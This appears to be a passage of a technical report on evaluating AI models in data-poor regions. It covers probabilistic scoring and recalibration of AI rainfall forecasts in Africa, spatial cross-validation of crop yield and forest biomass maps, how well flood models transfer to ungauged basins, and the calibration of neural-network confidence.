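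The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration built RFEv2 for famine early warning in Africa. It combines infrared and microwave data with daily gauge reports from the international network, on a grid of about ten kilometres. It is less accurate where few stations report, as in a country that shares only 18 of its gauges.

The three products are not independent. CHIRPS and RFEv2 use many of the same gauge reports, and CHIRPS version 2 estimates rain from cold cloud using a relationship fitted to an earlier NASA product that IMERG replaced. A good forecast score against all three is therefore weaker evidence than a good score against three independent measurements would be.

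Wang and colleagues also scored many products against 15,958 daily gauges, using the Kling-Gupta efficiency, a measure that combines correlation, average amount and variability and equals 1 for a perfect match. The final version of IMERG had a median of 0.62, ERA5 had 0.61 and CHIRPS had 0.36. The daily test puts CHIRPS at a disadvantage because it is designed for five-day and monthly totals. The test also gives more weight to regions with many gauges, where ERA5 performs best. Before any local gauge correction, their own product, which combines several of these sources, had a median correlation with daily gauges of 0.74 in cold and temperate climates but only 0.41 in the tropics. A correlation of 0.41 means the product accounts for about 17% of the day-to-day variation at a gauge. Part of the remaining variation comes from comparing a gauge at a single point with a whole grid cell.

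### The continuous ranked probability score

Rainfall forecasts are most useful as probabilities. Forecasters usually get these from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting state or in the model. Each forecast is a member of the ensemble. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole ensemble with the amount that fell:

CRPS = average distance from the members to the observation − ½ × average distance between two members

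The CRPS is in millimetres, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. Suppose four members forecast 0, 0, 4 and 12 mm, and 4 mm falls. The members miss by 4, 4, 0 and 8 mm, an average of 4 mm. The average distance between two members, counting every pairing including each member with itself, is 5 mm. The CRPS is the average miss minus half that distance, or 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 mm. If the day stays dry, the score is also 1.5 mm, and if 12 mm falls, it is 5.5 mm.

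A model that gives only one number has no spread, so its CRPS is the size of its error. Suppose such a model forecasts 4 mm, the average of the four members. It scores 4 mm on a dry day, 0 when 4 mm falls and 8 mm when 12 mm falls. If the ensemble's probabilities are correct, half of such days are dry, a quarter bring 4 mm and a quarter bring 12 mm. Over many such days, the average score is 2.5 mm for the ensemble and 4 mm for the single forecast.

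A direct comparison would favour ensembles over GraphCast because GraphCast gives a single forecast without probabilities. GraphCast might still be just as good at distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

### Recalibrating forecasts before comparing them

Isotonic distributional regression uses past records to turn any forecast into a probability forecast. It takes days with both a forecast and an observed amount, sorts them by forecast, and works out how often rain exceeded each threshold. It assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding a threshold.

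In an invented example, rain exceeded 5 mm on 10% of days with forecasts near 1 mm, 40% of those near 3 mm, 30% of those near 6 mm and 70% of those near 12 mm. The method assumes that the chance of exceeding 5 mm does not fall as the forecast rises, so it merges the 3 mm and 6 mm groups. If the two groups have the same number of days, both get a 35% chance. Repeating this for every threshold gives a full probability distribution for each forecast amount. Of all the distributions that satisfy the assumption, these have the lowest average CRPS on the records used.

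Recalibration corrects the forecast amounts but keeps the ranking of days from driest to wettest. It fully corrects a model that always forecasts twice the real rainfall, but does little for one that forecasts rain on the wrong days. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) showed this with simulated data in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. They made four forecasts from the same information, including an average, a median and a high estimate. The root mean square errors ranged from 7.6 to 12.5, but after recalibration all four forecasts had the same CRPS, 3.52.

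Comparing the scores before and after recalibration splits the CRPS into three parts:

CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

- Miscalibration is how much the score improves with recalibration.
- Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecast beats climatology.
- Uncertainty is the score of climatology itself, which depends only on how variable the rain is.

Suppose a raw forecast has a CRPS of 3.0 mm, climatology has 2.5 mm and the recalibrated forecast has 2.2 mm. Miscalibration is then 0.8 mm, discrimination is 0.3 mm and uncertainty is 2.5 mm, which combine as 0.8 − 0.3 + 2.5 = 3.0. A forecaster who saw only the raw score would reject the model as worse than climatology. The decomposition shows that the model can tell wetter days from drier ones but that its amounts need correcting. If discrimination were zero, recalibration could not make the model better than climatology,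 and the service would need a different model or better starting conditions.

The recalibrated score estimates what a forecast could achieve with a good correction. Making that correction in the target region still requires a record of the rain that fell there. If the record is a satellite product, the correction also fits the product's errors, which brings back some of the circularity of scoring a model against ERA5.

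### AI models against the physical model in Africa

Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, applied this method to Africa in a study released in September 2026. They tested three AI models from Google DeepMind:

- GraphCast, which learned by minimising squared error and gives a single forecast
- GenCast, which makes an ensemble by repeatedly turning random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead
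- FGN, which makes an ensemble by randomly varying its own parameters, and which its developers trained directly on the CRPS

The benchmark was the 50-member ensemble from IFS, ECMWF's physical model. IFS has used a grid of about 9 km since June 2023 and used one of about 18 km before that. The AI models use a 25 km grid.

Nath and colleagues scored forecasts one to nine days ahead for 2020 to 2025, although the IFS data lacked 2023 and the FGN data began in 2022. They fitted a separate recalibration for each combination of model, number of days ahead, reference product and climate zone, and tested each one on years left out of the fitting. For the three ensembles, they recalibrated the average of the members, which worked better than using every member.

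They also split the continent by season, altitude and rainfall. A grid cell counted as wet in a month if its normal rainfall was at least 1 mm a day. This prevents the Sahara, where nearly every forecast of no rain is right, from hiding what happens in farming areas. The results depended strongly on the reference:

| Reference | Whole continent | Wet areas | Dry areas | Wet areas above 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
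| IMERG | AI models ahead of IFS | AI ahead by about 0.17 mm a day | Little difference | No meaningful difference |
| RFEv2 | No significant difference | AI ahead by about 0.08 mm a day | Little difference | IFS slightly ahead for the first week |
| CHIRPS | All models except GraphCast worse than climatology | AI ahead by about 0.08 mm a day | All models worse than climatology | Too noisy to tell |

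In wet areas, the AI models scored higher against all three references. Their advantage was half as large against RFEv2 and CHIRPS as against IMERG, but so was IFS's advantage over climatology. The researchers suggest that each product limits how much skill any forecast can show against it. A noisier reference would lower that limit, because no forecast can predict the reference's errors.

The median gain over IFS was about 5%, except when scored against CHIRPS at seven and nine days ahead in two of the three seasons. The median includes only grid cells where the difference between the models was statistically significant, so the median over all cells could be smaller. Against IMERG, more than half of the cells usually passed that test. Against CHIRPS, about a quarter passed for the first five days and fewer after that. About one cell in ten would pass by chance at this threshold, so the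 CHIRPS result is weak evidence for any particular district.

Gains also varied by region and season. In the Congo Basin, the AI models were 3 to 5% better than IFS when scored against IMERG in every season, and the gain did not change with lead time. Nath and colleagues think sparse observations limit forecasts there by giving every model a poor starting state. In eastern and southern Africa, the gain reached 7 to 10% from February to May and from October to January. Around Cameroon and Gabon, it was above 15% for one-day forecasts from June to September but fell quickly to between 2 and 5% at longer lead times.

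June to September, the main rainy season in West Africa, was the hardest season for every model. Even in wet areas, IFS was no better than climatology after five to seven days. The AI models beat climatology for about seven days when scored against RFEv2 and CHIRPS, but for all nine days when scored against IMERG. Large, organised storm systems bring much of this season's rain, and global models represent them poorly.

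The AI models' advantage shrank with altitude and disappeared above 2,000 metres. In dry areas above that height, IFS scored better than the AI models against both RFEv2 and CHIRPS. The researchers suggest this is because its finer grid can represent the sinking air that keeps some mountain areas dry. That grid is still too coarse to represent storms, which need a grid of about four kilometres. The score for wet areas above 2,000 metres comes from few grid cells, so it provides little evidence about the Ethiopian Highlands, where millions of people farm.

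After recalibration, GraphCast was almost as good as FGN, although FGN was clearly better over larger areas at longer ranges. A weather service that can run only one forecast a day could still give useful odds of rain for each place. But isotonic recalibration treats each grid cell separately, and forecasting the chance that a whole river basin floods requires ensemble members that each show a consistent pattern of rain across the basin.

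Google.org funded the study, and Nath and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the design or analysis. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the AI models on the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts, from years that overlap with the test period. Nath and colleagues therefore used only 2024 and 2025 for the percentage comparisons with IFS, and the gains remained.

### Why the CHIRPS scores may be wrong

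IFS, GenCast and FGN scored worse than climatology for Africa as a whole when CHIRPS was the reference, mostly because of the dry areas. In those areas, their recalibrated scores were about 0.4 mm a day worse than climatology's, a large gap in places that normally get less than 1 mm a day. GraphCast's score there was only about 0.02 mm a day worse.

A flaw in CHIRPS version 2 could explain this. The product estimates rainfall by multiplying normal rainfall by a percentage, so where normal rainfall is zero, the estimate before any gauge adjustment is also zero, however large the storm. Nath and colleagues built their climatology from the same product. Where CHIRPS always records zero, their climatology forecasts zero every day and gets a perfect score, while a model that gives any chance of rain scores worse.

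Nath and colleagues think GraphCast did better because its training favours a sharper choice between rain and no rain, whereas the ensembles leave some chance of rain. If so, GraphCast scored better by matching an error in CHIRPS. CHIRPS also has too many rainy days in places with low but non-zero rainfall, which adds more noise to the dry-area scores.

The models could also be at fault. Physical and AI models both produce too much very light rain, which is most noticeable in deserts. But that should lower their scores against every reference, and Nath and colleagues report dry-area scores worse than climatology only against CHIRPS, so CHIRPS is the likelier cause. Neither explanation fully explains GraphCast's lead, because recalibration should remove much of a steady drizzle from the other models as well.

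Only rain gauges can settle whether it rained in the dry areas on days when the ensembles gave a chance of rain and CHIRPS recorded zero. All three satellite products can be wrong about whether rain reached the ground, because it may evaporate on the way down in dry air. The gauges would need to be ones that CHIRPS does not use. Dinku and colleagues chose stations at least 25 kilometres from any that CHIRPS used. A gauge with five rainy days a year would take six years to record 30 of them. Ten such gauges could record 50 in one year, though some of those records might come from the same storm.

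Even without new gauges, rerunning the test with version 3 of CHIRPS would partly show how much the result depends on version 2's method. Funk and colleagues changed the calculation in version 3 so that cold cloud can add rain to the estimate even where the normal amount is zero, although the product still reduces its estimates in very dry places. Version 3 comes in two daily forms, one that divides the five-day totals using IMERG and one that uses ERA5. The IMERG form is the better choice here because the AI models were trained on ERA5. The Climate Hazards Center, which produces CHIRPS, will retire version 2 after 31 December 2026, so services that use it to check forecasts will have to switch anyway.

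### Better than IFS, but good enough?

AI models trained on ERA5 can outperform a leading physical model even where there are few observations. Nath and colleagues found that three AI models forecast rain better than one such physical model in wet parts of Africa, even though ERA5 represents rain badly. Ligawa and colleagues found that GraphCast's errors were about twice as large in Africa as is typical for Europe. These findings are compatible because a model can be the best available in Africa and still be much worse there than in Europe.

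A 5% gain over IFS may also make little practical difference. Suppose IFS is no better than climatology a week ahead in the West African monsoon, and both have a CRPS of 2.5 mm. A model that is 5% better would have a CRPS of about 2.4 mm. A farmer deciding whether to sow would learn hardly more from it than from the date the rains usually start. One day ahead, when IFS already has skill, the same 5% gain improves a forecast people can use.

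Average scores can also hide how well models forecast the heaviest rain, which matters most for flood warnings. Nath and colleagues did not test extremes separately, and they note that other studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI or physical models handle them better. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adapts the recalibrated CRPS to give more weight to extreme events.

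Schmitt and colleagues retrained AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, on IMERG rainfall instead of ERA5 rainfall and called the result Laxmi. When both models were scored against IMERG, Laxmi's CRPS for one-day forecasts was 19% lower than that of AIFS. Laxmi was also the best model at forecasting totals of 50 and 100 mm in ten storms that hit India, ranking first in 12 of 20 comparisons. At 250 mm, Laxmi and IFS each ranked first in five storms. The result at 250 mm is more impressive for IFS because, unlike Laxmi, it was not trained on the reference dataset.

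### Tests against gauges in Ecuador and Brazil

Laxmi was trained on the same product used to score it, which partly explains its score. Iza Wong's study in Ecuador avoids this problem by using gauges. Ecuador has rainforest, high mountains and a wet coast. Of its manual stations, 821 had records between 1980 and 2024, but only 216 had data for at least half of that period, and 30 had good enough data to test forecasts for 2023 and 2024.

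Iza Wong compared IFS, GraphCast and several versions of AIFS at those 30 stations. The AIFS versions trained on IMERG or on MSWEP, the product that Wang and colleagues develop, were best at forecasting whether rain would exceed most of the thresholds tested and had the smallest overall bias. GraphCast did worst on the coast. Training on satellite rainfall therefore helped even when the forecasts were scored against gauges, which makes it less likely that Laxmi's gain came only from its reference dataset.

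IFS forecast too much rain in total, but it and another high-resolution physical model showed the position and size of extreme rainfall more accurately than the AI models did. Iza Wong attributes this to the physical models' finer grids and physical equations. All the models were less accurate for heavier rain. Thirty stations record few extreme days in two years, so the comparison is less certain for extreme rain than for ordinary rain.

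*Prithvi-Precip* (2026) reports that AI forecasts, including those of AIFS, were less accurate when tested against hourly gauges in Brazil than in the mid-latitudes. Part of the gap comes from comparing gauges with large grid cells, and part from rain being harder to predict in the tropics. Adding satellite observations to the starting state improved the forecasts more in Brazil than in the United States, probably because the reanalysis starting state was less accurate in Brazil.

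## Testing crop and satellite models on regions left out of training

Developers of crop or forest maps usually have only one set of labelled points for both training and testing, so most use cross-validation. They divide the points into, say, ten groups, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test group once. The same model can look useful or worthless depending on how they group the points.

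### Why random splits inflate the score

Standard cross-validation assigns data points to groups at random. Suppose surveyors visited 20 maize fields in each of 100 villages. In a random ten-way split, a test field has on average about 17 fields from its own village in the training data, with much the same soil, rain and planting date. A model can score well by predicting a yield close to those of neighbouring fields, even if it has learned nothing that applies to villages without surveyed fields.

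Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured this effect for forest biomass, the above-ground weight of living trees. They used logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries to calculate the biomass of one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from satellite, climate, terrain and soil data for about 28,000 squares. With a random ten-way split, the model had an R² of 0.53, so its predictions accounted for about half the variation in biomass. The typical error was 19% of the average biomass.

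But the biomass of two squares remained correlated up to about 120 kilometres apart, so nearly every test square had training squares nearby with similar biomass. Ploton and colleagues grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 kilometres across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 26%. Predicting the training squares' average biomass everywhere, without satellite or climate data, gave an error of 27.7%.

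The researchers also tested 1,000 squares one at a time, removing all training squares within a certain radius of each. R² was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 kilometres and close to zero beyond 100 kilometres. They kept only test squares whose satellite and environmental values stayed within the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar conditions did not cause the drop.

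A model that received only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The satellite and environmental data could also predict where a square was, with a typical error of about 25 kilometres. The full model was probably using these data to infer a square's rough location, then predicting the biomass common in that area. Ploton and colleagues found a similar pattern in the data behind a global map of nematodes, tiny soil worms. The published model used 73 variables and had an R² of 0.86, while a model using only coordinates had an R² of 0.80.

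Ploton and colleagues suspect that random splits also explain why two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa despite good test scores. They could not check, because the maps' makers had not released the training data.

### How to leave out whole regions

A held-out region test uses the same cycle of training and scoring but puts all the points from one place in either the training set or the test set. The procedure below works for blocks, countries and continents.

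1. Match the unit to the planned use. If the model will fill gaps between surveyed villages, hold out villages or blocks of land. If it will move to a new country, hold out countries. If the nearest training data are on another continent, hold out continents.

2. Assign every point to a unit before doing anything else with the data. Blocks should usually be wider than the distance over which the outcome stays correlated.

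3. Train a new model for each held-out unit. Anything that learns from the data, including filling in missing values, choosing variables and tuning the algorithm's settings, must use only the training units. A developer who tries 50 settings and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out countries has used those countries for training.

4. Score a simple baseline on the same points. The average of the training regions is a good choice because it would also be available in a region without data.

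5. Report the score for each unit separately, as well as the pooled score. With only five countries, one unusual country can change the average a great deal.

Leaving out a region also shrinks the training set, so a drop in the score can come from having less data as well as from the distance between the training and test regions. The 2025 paper *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing* separates the two effects for river models. It keeps 17 river basins for testing, then trains one model on basins from a single region and another on a similar number of basins drawn at random from all regions. Any difference between the two models' scores then reflects where the training data came from.

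### Maize yields in a country left out

Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, compared the two kinds of split on 6,404 maize yield records from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania, for the years 2017 to 2022. The models received one of three sets of inputs:

- spectral data: brightness in ten bands from the Sentinel-2 satellites, plus vegetation and water indices and rainfall statistics
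- embeddings from Prithvi, a foundation model that IBM and NASA trained on satellite images of the United States
- embeddings from ViT-Base, a general image model trained on ordinary photographs

Adjei combined each set with three algorithms: ridge regression, which is linear, and random forest and XGBoost, which both use decision trees. Adjei tested each of the nine combinations with a random five-way split and by leaving out one country at a time, which makes 18 conditions. The gap in the last column is the difference between the two scores.

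| Inputs | Algorithm | R², random split | R², country left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Ridge | 0.191 | −0.093 | 0.284 |
| Spectral | Random forest | 0.289 | −0.073 | 0.362 |
| Spectral | XGBoost | 0.291 | −0.068 | 0.359 |
| Prithvi | Ridge | 0.180 | −0.027 | 0.207 |
| Prithvi | Random forest | 0.294 | −0.068 | 0.362 |
| Prithvi | XGBoost | 0.300 | −0.060 | 0.360 |
| ViT-Base | Ridge | 0.169 | −0.036 | 0.205 |
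| ViT-Base | Random forest | 0.211 | −0.042 | 0.253 |
| ViT-Base | XGBoost | 0.219 | −0.040 | 0.259 |

The gaps range from 0.205 to 0.362. Adjei's text gives a range of 0.216 to 0.384, but this doesn't match the paper's tables. The 0.384 is probably a typing error, because the gap for ridge regression on spectral data is 0.191 − (−0.093) = 0.284.

Every combination had a positive R² with the random split and a negative one with a country left out. Prithvi had no meaningful advantage over the spectral data. Its best random-split R² was 0.300, against 0.291 for the spectral data, and its lead with a country left out was much smaller than the differences between countries. The standard deviation of R² across the five countries was between 0.32 and 0.70 for each combination.

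### How R² becomes negative

R² compares the model's errors with the variation in the test data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the test average)

This is the squared-error skill score used for weather forecasts, with the average of the test fields in place of climatology. A model scores below 0 if its predictions are worse than using the test country's average yield for every field. Ploton and colleagues instead used the squared correlation, which cannot be negative and is unaffected by errors in the overall level of the predictions, so their 0.14 and Adjei's −0.03 are on different scales.

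Suppose a model has no useful information about Nigeria and predicts the average yield of the other four countries for every Nigerian field. Its mean squared error is the variance of Nigerian yields plus the square of the difference between the two averages. After dividing by the variance, the formula simplifies to:

R² = −(difference between the averages ÷ standard deviation in the test country)²

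Yields in Nigeria average 1,256 kg per hectare, with a standard deviation of 1,222, while the other four countries average about 3,034. Predicting the other countries' average for every Nigerian yield would be too high by 1,778 on average, which gives an R² of −(1,778 ÷ 1,222)², or about −2.12. The same calculation gives −0.63 for Rwanda, where yields are much higher than elsewhere, and −0.14 for Tanzania, where they are close to the average of the others.

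The trained models did better than this baseline, which had a pooled R² of about −0.14 across the five countries. So they had learned something that carried over to regions left out of training, but not enough to make up for getting the level of yields wrong.

The pooled scores also understate the failure a user would see. Pooling adds the differences between countries to the variation in the test data, so the same errors lower R² less. When Adjei calculated R² within each left-out country and averaged the five results, the nine combinations scored between −0.47 and −0.63. These figures are closer to what an agriculture ministry would get, because it would use the model in one country.

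Differences between countries also help explain the good random-split scores. The random split pooled all five countries, although Adjei describes its scores as within-country performance. Based on the country averages in the paper, a model that predicted only each country's average yield would have an R² of about 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the best model in the random split. Much of that model's apparent skill could therefore come from distinguishing between countries, such as Rwanda and Nigeria, which doesn't help identify the better fields within either one.

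This also suggests using the national average yield as a simple alternative in a new country. Predicting the average for each of the five countries would have scored about 0.27 on the pooled data, against −0.03 for the best model with a country left out of training. These averages come from the test records, so official statistics would do somewhat worse. But a ministry that has a reasonable national yield figure should check whether a model trained elsewhere predicts better than that figure.

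### Why the maize models failed, and the limits of the test

Adjei attributes the errors to a frequency shift in yields between countries. Average yields in Rwanda are 3.2 times those in Nigeria, and these two countries, whose yields differ most from the others', were the hardest to predict. The shift is probably part of the explanation, but different averages alone would do little harm if the model could infer them from its inputs. If low-yielding maize looked the same from space in every country, a model trained elsewhere would predict low yields for Nigeria. The inputs must have lacked much of what makes yields differ, such as fertiliser, seed variety and soil fertility. Adjei also suggests adding these.

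A developer with a few local harvest records can check whether the model ranks fields correctly within the new country. If it does, correcting its average prediction may be enough. Otherwise, the model needs better inputs or local training.

The study has several limits, most of which Adjei discusses:

- It used one composite image per season, made from the median values over the growing season. Prithvi was built for sequences of images, so the test discarded information about when the crop greened and ripened.
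- The Prithvi encoder was frozen, meaning that Adjei did not adjust it to African maize. Fine-tuning might give better results.
- Nigeria had almost no field records with coordinates. Adjei used average yields for administrative districts and placed each one at the centre of its district, where there may be no maize at all.
- The spectral data came from a 500-metre radius around each field. That is about 79 hectares, so a half-hectare plot makes up less than 1% of the area.

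The Nigerian labels were not the main cause of the failure. Without Nigeria, the pooled R² for spectral data fell to between −0.14 and −0.28, partly because the models had lost their examples of low yields and did worse in Malawi, where yields are also low.

The results are strong evidence against using a random-split score to predict performance in a new country, but much weaker evidence about how well a fine-tuned model could transfer if it were given observations of the field itself through the season.

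### Why flood models transfer better

Models trained on other regions predict river flow fairly well. Only a few per cent of the world's river basins have a gauge that measures flow, and richer countries publish far more gauge data. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at Google on 5,680 gauges to forecast flow in basins without gauges. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which works through a sequence one day at a time and carries information forward.

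The model's inputs are 365 days of past weather over the basin, a seven-day weather forecast, and fixed attributes of the basin such as its area, elevation and climate, with no river measurements. Nearing and colleagues randomly divided the gauges into ten groups and scored the predictions at each gauge using a model trained without data from that gauge or from the test period.

The model's flood predictions were evaluated with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted floods that happened with the share of actual floods that the model predicted. If a river has 10 floods and the model predicts 10, of which 4 are right, both shares are 40% and F1 is 0.4. For floods of a size expected once in two years, the model beat GloFAS, the global flood forecasting system that ECMWF runs, at 70% of gauges. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the same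 day. The comparison favoured GloFAS because its developers had calibrated it at some of the test gauges.

The F1 scores were still modest. For five-year floods, the average ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, compared with 0.15 to 0.32 for GloFAS. Nearing and colleagues report that the model's forecasts in Africa are about as good as those of existing systems in Europe.

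The river model most likely transfers better because the relation between its inputs and outcomes changes less from place to place. River flow is mostly the rain and snowmelt of the past days and months minus what evaporates, and the model receives the weather that drives all of these. A satellite image of maize reflects the farmer's decisions but doesn't record them. The river model also learned from more than 150,000 basin-years of data covering thousands of basins in many climates, while each of Adjei's models learned from four countries. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time across both problems.

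The Limpopo basin in southern Africa fits the first explanation. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) reports that LSTM models did poorly at capturing the important changes in flow there, perhaps because people transfer water between basins. Weather data don't include these transfers, just as satellite images don't show fertiliser.

The scoring also makes floods look easier to predict than maize. Nearing and colleagues calculated the five-year flood level separately for the modelled and observed flows, and counted a success when each flow crossed its own level within two days of the other. A model that always forecast half the real flow could therefore get a perfect F1. This kind of error in the overall level made R² negative for Nigerian maize.

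Measures that count such errors still show useful transfer. The model's Kling-Gupta efficiency, which takes the average amount into account, was about as high in basins without gauges as that of GloFAS was in basins with them. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) reports tests of a newer river model at 480 stations left out of its training. The median R² was 0.545, but the mean was only 0.202, which suggests that the model failed badly at a minority of stations. Without a gauge, users could not tell whether it was failing on their river.

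Nearing and colleagues trained a second model to predict from basin attributes whether their flood model would score above or below the average F1 at gauges left out of training. The predictions were right about 73% of the time, and the flood model tended to do worse in dry and large basins. This gives a forecaster limited warning before using the flood model on a new river.

The main results come from a random split by gauge, so they share a weakness with the biomass scores. One gauge on a river can be used for training and another for testing, even though much of the water passing the lower one has already passed the upper one. Nearing and colleagues also ran tests that left out whole continents, climate zones and groups of separate watersheds, and a forecaster in a country with no gauges should look at those results first. In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues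 (2026) argue more broadly that the evidence for the system depends on several subjective choices whose implications Google's researchers did not acknowledge.

Google has since replaced the model. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026) compares the new version with the old one's same-day estimates in 1,223 basins. The new version extends the range of reliable forecasts by six days in basins with gauges, but by only one day in basins without them. River models do transfer to basins without gauges, but most of the recent improvement has been in basins that already had measurements.

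### Is leaving out regions too pessimistic?

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject the method that Ploton and colleagues recommend. They argue that a map's accuracy is its average error over every location on it, including the many close to a training point, so a test that scores only locations far from the training points makes the map look worse than it is.

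Some researchers think the best way to estimate a map's average error is to use a probability sample, in which every location has a known chance of selection. If surveyors choose test locations at random, the average error there is a fair estimate for the whole map. Some test locations may be next to training points, but that doesn't matter because some of the map's other locations are too.

One study tested how well cross-validation estimates a model's error by treating an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 by 1,642 kilometres, as the truth. It drew 500 training points, fitted a random forest and compared the model's real error over the whole map with the cross-validation estimates, repeating this 500 times for each sampling pattern. Random splits estimated the error almost correctly when the points were spread over the area, but underestimated it when the points were clustered.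 Spatial methods overestimated the error every time, and the method that removed training points within 350 kilometres of the test point did so the most.

Distances to the nearest data explain much of this. With 500 points scattered at random over the area, a typical location is about 28 kilometres from the nearest point, so the 350-kilometre test measured the accuracy of predictions that the map almost never required. The central African inventories had dense clusters of data with large unsampled areas between them, so many predictions were for places far from any data. Ploton's and Wadoux's tests can therefore both give correct results for the maps they were used on.

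*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) proposes testing a model on predictions as hard as those it will make in use. A developer measures the distance from each location on the map to the nearest training point, then forms the test groups so that the distances between test and training points have a similar distribution. If half of the map lies within 10 kilometres of a training point and the other half beyond 100, the test should contain both kinds of prediction in about equal numbers. The result comes close to a random split when the training points are scattered across the map, but resembles leaving out regions when the target area is far from them. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software for an earlier version of this method, which tests one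 point at a time.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with scattered, unevenly spread and clustered training points, and added a case where they applied the model to a new region. The matched splits gave reliable error estimates in the first three cases.

Another option is to keep the test predictions and change how much each one counts. In a follow-up paper on clustered data, Wadoux and several of the same critics suggested weighting test points by how densely surveyors had sampled the area around them (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022, *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*). Brenning and Suesse (2026, *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*) choose weights that make the test points resemble the whole map in environmental conditions and distance from training data.

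One example is air pollution in Germany, where half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of areas. Pollution varies more in cities, so the usual tests overstated the error for the mostly rural country. Estimates weighted to represent the whole map were typically 15 to 35% lower. If 80 of 100 stations are in cities, where the squared error is 3, and 20 are in the countryside, where it is 1, the plain average is 2.6. If only 10% of the map is urban, the weighted average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The typical error, which is the square root of the average, falls from 1.6 to 1.1.

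Weighting cannot replace missing data. In the German case, the unevenly weighted stations gave only as much information as 63 equally weighted ones would. If the test data include no fields from a dry savanna, weighting the other fields cannot show how the model performs there.

This problem is hardest when a model is applied to a country without any labelled data. When Linnenbrink and colleagues applied the model to a new region, every cross-validation method underestimated its error, including the spatial and matched splits. The training data did not include the new region's conditions, so no way of splitting the data could reproduce them. The estimates were more accurate for the parts of the new region that resembled the training data.

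For such a country, a score from a held-out region is therefore more likely to be too good than too bad, although a single result can mislead in either direction. In Adjei's data, a developer who left out only Tanzania would get an R² of −0.14 by predicting the training average, while the same method gives −2.12 in Nigeria.

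## Whether a model's confidence reveals the failure

A developer with no labelled fields in a target region cannot run a held-out region test there. The model still outputs a confidence for every pixel, and a map would be much safer to use if that confidence fell wherever the model was wrong. In practice, confidence often falls, but much less than accuracy does.

### Where a confidence score comes from

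For each pixel, a neural network classifier calculates one score per class, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a model gives a pixel scores of 4 for wheat, 2 for maize and 0 for forest. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities, and the highest, about 87% for wheat, is the model's confidence. The probabilities always add up to 100% across the classes on the model's list, and the formula doesn't measure how similar the pixel is to the training data. A model that has never trained on cassava will therefore label a cassava field with high confidence if one listed class scores well above the others.

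Training tends to push a network's confidence up because the algorithm raises the probability the network gives to the correct class for each training example. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, the algorithm can still reduce the training loss by making the network more confident. They compared an old 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched.

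Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by one number, the temperature, which the developer fits on labelled examples kept out of training. With a temperature of 2, the model still labels the pixel wheat, but its confidence falls from 87% to 67%. The method worked well on most of their datasets, but it assumes that the examples used for fitting come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives later. A temperature fitted on French fields corrects the model's confidence in France, but correcting it in Zambia requires Zambian labels, just as recalibrating a rainfall forecast requires local rainfall records.

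*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that some networks become highly confident far from their training data. These networks consist of many linear pieces. If an input moves far enough away in almost any direction, it ends up on a single piece, where the gaps between the class scores grow without limit. Larger gaps mean higher confidence. Tripling the scores in the wheat example to 12, 6 and 0, for instance, raises the confidence to 99.8%. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this, because the gaps keep growing.

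The proof requires inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a limit. It also doesn't cover transformers, which many recent satellite models use. So it doesn't prove that a crop model will be overconfident in a new country, but it shows that a common type of classifier has no built-in mechanism that lowers confidence on unfamiliar input.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of equal width, and compares the two within each bin:

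expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model labels 100 pixels. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the pixels, which is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

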